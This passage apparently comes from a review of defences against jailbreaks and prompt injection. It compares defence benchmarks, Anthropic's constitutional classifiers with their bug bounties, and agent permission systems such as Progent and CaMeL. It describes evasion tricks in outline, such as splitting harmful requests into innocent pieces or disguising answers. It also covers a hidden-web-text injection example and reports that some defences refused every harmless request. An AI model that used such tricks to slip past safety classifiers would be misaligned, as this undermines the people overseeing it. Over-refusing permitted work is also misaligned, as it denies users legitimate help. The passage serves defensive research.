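| SafeDecoding | 28% | 17.6% | 6.4% | 14.6 s |
| SafeProbing | 12% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 15.5 s |
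| JBShield | 20% | 3.6% | 87.6% | 11.0 s |
| Self-Eval | 44% | 17.8% | 5.2% | 14.4 s |
| Aligner | 2% | 4.2% | 16.4% | 93.5 s |
| PARDEN | 0% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 123.3 s |

AutoDAN was the most successful attack on the undefended agent. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, came second with an ASR of 62%. GCG had an ASR of 0% even without a defence, so these results can't show which defences stop it. They also don't show whether GCG failed because of Llama's training or the attack's settings.

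Each attack success rate for a single attack comes from 50 requests, so one request changes it by two percentage points. AutoDAN failed on only five more requests with In-Context Defense than with no defence, which could be chance. It failed on 28 more with Self-Reminder, which is just as simple but raised over-refusal from 8% to 22%.

Paraphrasing stopped every AutoDAN attempt. It also cut the success rate of CodeChameleon from 62% to 0% and that of DeepInception, which uses nested fiction, from 42% to 0%. Those two attacks depend more on disguising the request than on exact words, so the paraphrases probably removed the disguise and left a plain request that Llama refused. Paraphrasing seems to have damaged harmless requests too. Over-refusal rose to 33.2%, response time tripled, and the average usefulness rating fell from 76% to 47%. Harmful answers to plainly worded requests also increased,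 from 2.5% to 6.5%, perhaps because paraphrasing sometimes softened the words that had prompted a refusal.

Prompt Guard stopped all the attacks, but the agent also refused every harmless request. The classifier's threshold may have been unsuitable. With Robust Aligned, another defence, the agent also refused every harmless request, yet CodeChameleon still succeeded 24% of the time.

XSTest's harmless requests are written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Over-refusal rates on XSTest are therefore useful for comparing defences but much higher than most users would experience.

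SafeProbing has perhaps the best balance in the table. It cut the average ASR to 5.1% and added less than two seconds, with slightly less over-refusal than the undefended agent. But on Qwen3.5-4B, the other model Mia and colleagues tested, it doubled the response time and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 7.6%. They ran the nine attacks only with Llama, so SafeProbing's effect on attacks against Qwen is unknown.

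Mia and colleagues also combined security, usefulness and efficiency into an overall score. With Llama, Self-Eval, which has a model check the text for harm, came first with 97.1, and the undefended agent came second with 96.5. The security part of the score is based on XSTest's plainly worded requests, which the undefended agent already handled well. With Self-Eval in place, AutoDAN still succeeded on 44% of requests, so the ranking is a poor guide to protection against jailbreaks.

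Some defences made a model less safe on plain requests. The rate of harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 23.8% on Llama with Aligner, and from 3.7% to 44.3% on Qwen with PARDEN. Perhaps Aligner's rewriting turned some refusals into answers, but the published rates don't show the cause of either increase.

A defence's effect on response time is also easy to misread. SafeDecoding cut Qwen's response time from 72 to 32 seconds by reducing the model's reasoning from an average of 1,020 tokens to 11, and the usefulness rating fell from 76% to 57%. Self-Eval added less than a second to Llama's response time on ordinary requests, but raised it from 122 to 503 seconds under the planning attack TRACE.

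### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its own safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. They started from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules on permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model generated training examples of both kinds of content, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They can adapt the classifiers to a new threat by changing the rules and generating new data.

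The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. In 2023, Deng and colleagues inferred that Bard ran a similar check on its replies.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

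That prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical. The researchers then trained a second version, focused on chemical weapons, and tested it with automated jailbreaks. The model refused over 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The 0.38-point increase therefore applies to the second version, not to the prototype that people tested for 3,000 hours. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

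*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in that generation. Attackers could split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

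The researchers' first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It increased computing costs by half. They reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first check costs $c_1$, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction $f$ of traffic reaches the second, the average cost is

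$$C=c_1+f\,c_2$$

The weaker classifier used about a third as much compute as the better one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the better one uses 1 unit of compute per request, the two together use an average of about $0.33+0.1\times1=0.43$ units.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the model has already computed. For the activations $h_t$ at token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

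$$p_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned values and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. This is much like the refusal score, except that training chooses the direction $w$ to separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The probe's own cost is close to zero, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, in line with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. For the exchanges it passes on, the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier, which tend to make different mistakes.

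In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The first column compares the extra computation with that of the older design, as the researchers rebuilt it for this study.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
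| Older design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and well supported. Anthropic says the final version adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model. It also says refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the rebuilt older design in the table, refusals fell by about a third. The final version refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

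The evidence that the final version is harder to jailbreak is weaker because the counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The test questions, the bounty and the protected models also changed between some of the tests.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. But experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. The classifiers also cover only a narrow set of subjects, so these tests don't cover jailbreaks that get help with fraud, for example.

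OpenAI has a similar two-stage system, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which uses more compute, examines only the conversations that do.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The defences described so far try to stop a model from being fooled, while *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits the damage if it is. It applies the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its task requires. Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. Ordinary software does the checking, so no prompt can make it skip a rule.

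For a trip to Lisbon, the rules might allow the agent to search for flights and hotels and to pay up to 600 euros. If hidden text on a hotel's page makes the agent try to email the traveller's passport scan to a stranger, Progent blocks the email because no rule allows it.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and updates them as the task develops. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

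$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

so that it allows nothing new. A logic solver checks this condition. Any expansion needs approval, for example from the user, even if hidden text has fooled the model that proposed it. In Shi and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, only 6% of updates needed approval.

With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed almost as many tasks with Progent on both benchmarks. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions to imitate a careless user. This removed the guarantee against new permissions, so the low rates depended partly on attacks failing to fool the model that writes the policies. When a person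 reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

Most of the failures on ASB involved malicious tool calls that closely resembled legitimate ones. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does nothing about harmful text. It also can't correct a user who approves the wrong expansion.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before it sees any outside material. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads web pages and emails and extracts values such as a price. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

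Hidden text on the hotel's page can therefore reach only the quarantined model. The text can't add a step to the plan, but it can corrupt a value, for instance by replacing the hotel's account number with a thief's. So CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before a payment, a policy checks the labels and can reject an account number that came from a web page. The policy would also reject a legitimate payment to an account number on an invoice, so strict rules can stop an agent from doing its job.

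The labels matter as well as the separation. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model when CaMeL's policy checks were off. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. But *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo and reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded, while the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks. With Progent, the agent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks succeeded. CaMeL also used more tokens on AgentDojo, 6.09 million to Progent's 2.60 million, according to *AgentSys* (2026). *CapLite* (2026) tested 15 small models and found that CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks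 but completed less than half as much work per token as Progent. *SecureClaw*, *AgentSys* and *CapLite* each present a rival defence.

CaMeL also takes more preparation to set up. The privileged model must plan how to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so developers have to document the exact form of that output in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found this necessary for reasonable performance, but describes it as a modest, one-time job. CaMeL checks its policies only just before each tool call, so an agent can do a lot of work before it is stopped at a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks some rules against the whole plan before it runs.

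CaMeL and Progent mainly protect an honest user from prompt injection. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and Progent bases its rules on it. If the user is the attacker, as with AutoDAN and MASTERKEY, CaMeL's plan or Progent's rules may fit the harmful task. A developer can add fixed rules that apply to every user, but those work only for harms that someone anticipated. An honest user may also tell the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contains. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a limit of all such defences, because the user has authorised the document to direct the agent.

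### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks adapted to each of 12 recent defences bypassed all of them. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them.

Mia and colleagues used nine general-purpose attacks, none of them designed to beat a particular defence. AutoDAN's 0% success rate against paraphrasing therefore shows that the published attack failed, but an attacker who knew about the paraphrasing might do much better. The low rates for Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo need the same caution, because that benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. The over-refusal rates and response times don't have this problem, because the researchers measured them on XSTest requests without any jailbreak. For many defences, the drawbacks are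 therefore better established than the benefits.

Testing a defence against a persistent attacker gives stronger evidence than testing it with fixed prompts. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built 21 scenarios in which an attacker model sees the target's earlier replies and changes its approach. When they scored only the first attempt, ASR was 0% to 1%, too low to tell much about which defences were stronger. Anthropic's bounty programmes also provide this stronger evidence, because they let people keep trying for money.

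Researchers can avoid guessing how skilled an attacker will be by assuming that the attack on the model has already succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this for a permission system by inserting the malicious tool call directly into the agent's run. In 78% of the cases where the system failed (14 cases), the malicious call was the same type of action as the user's task. In a separate test of ordinary use, the system reduced the share of tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points.
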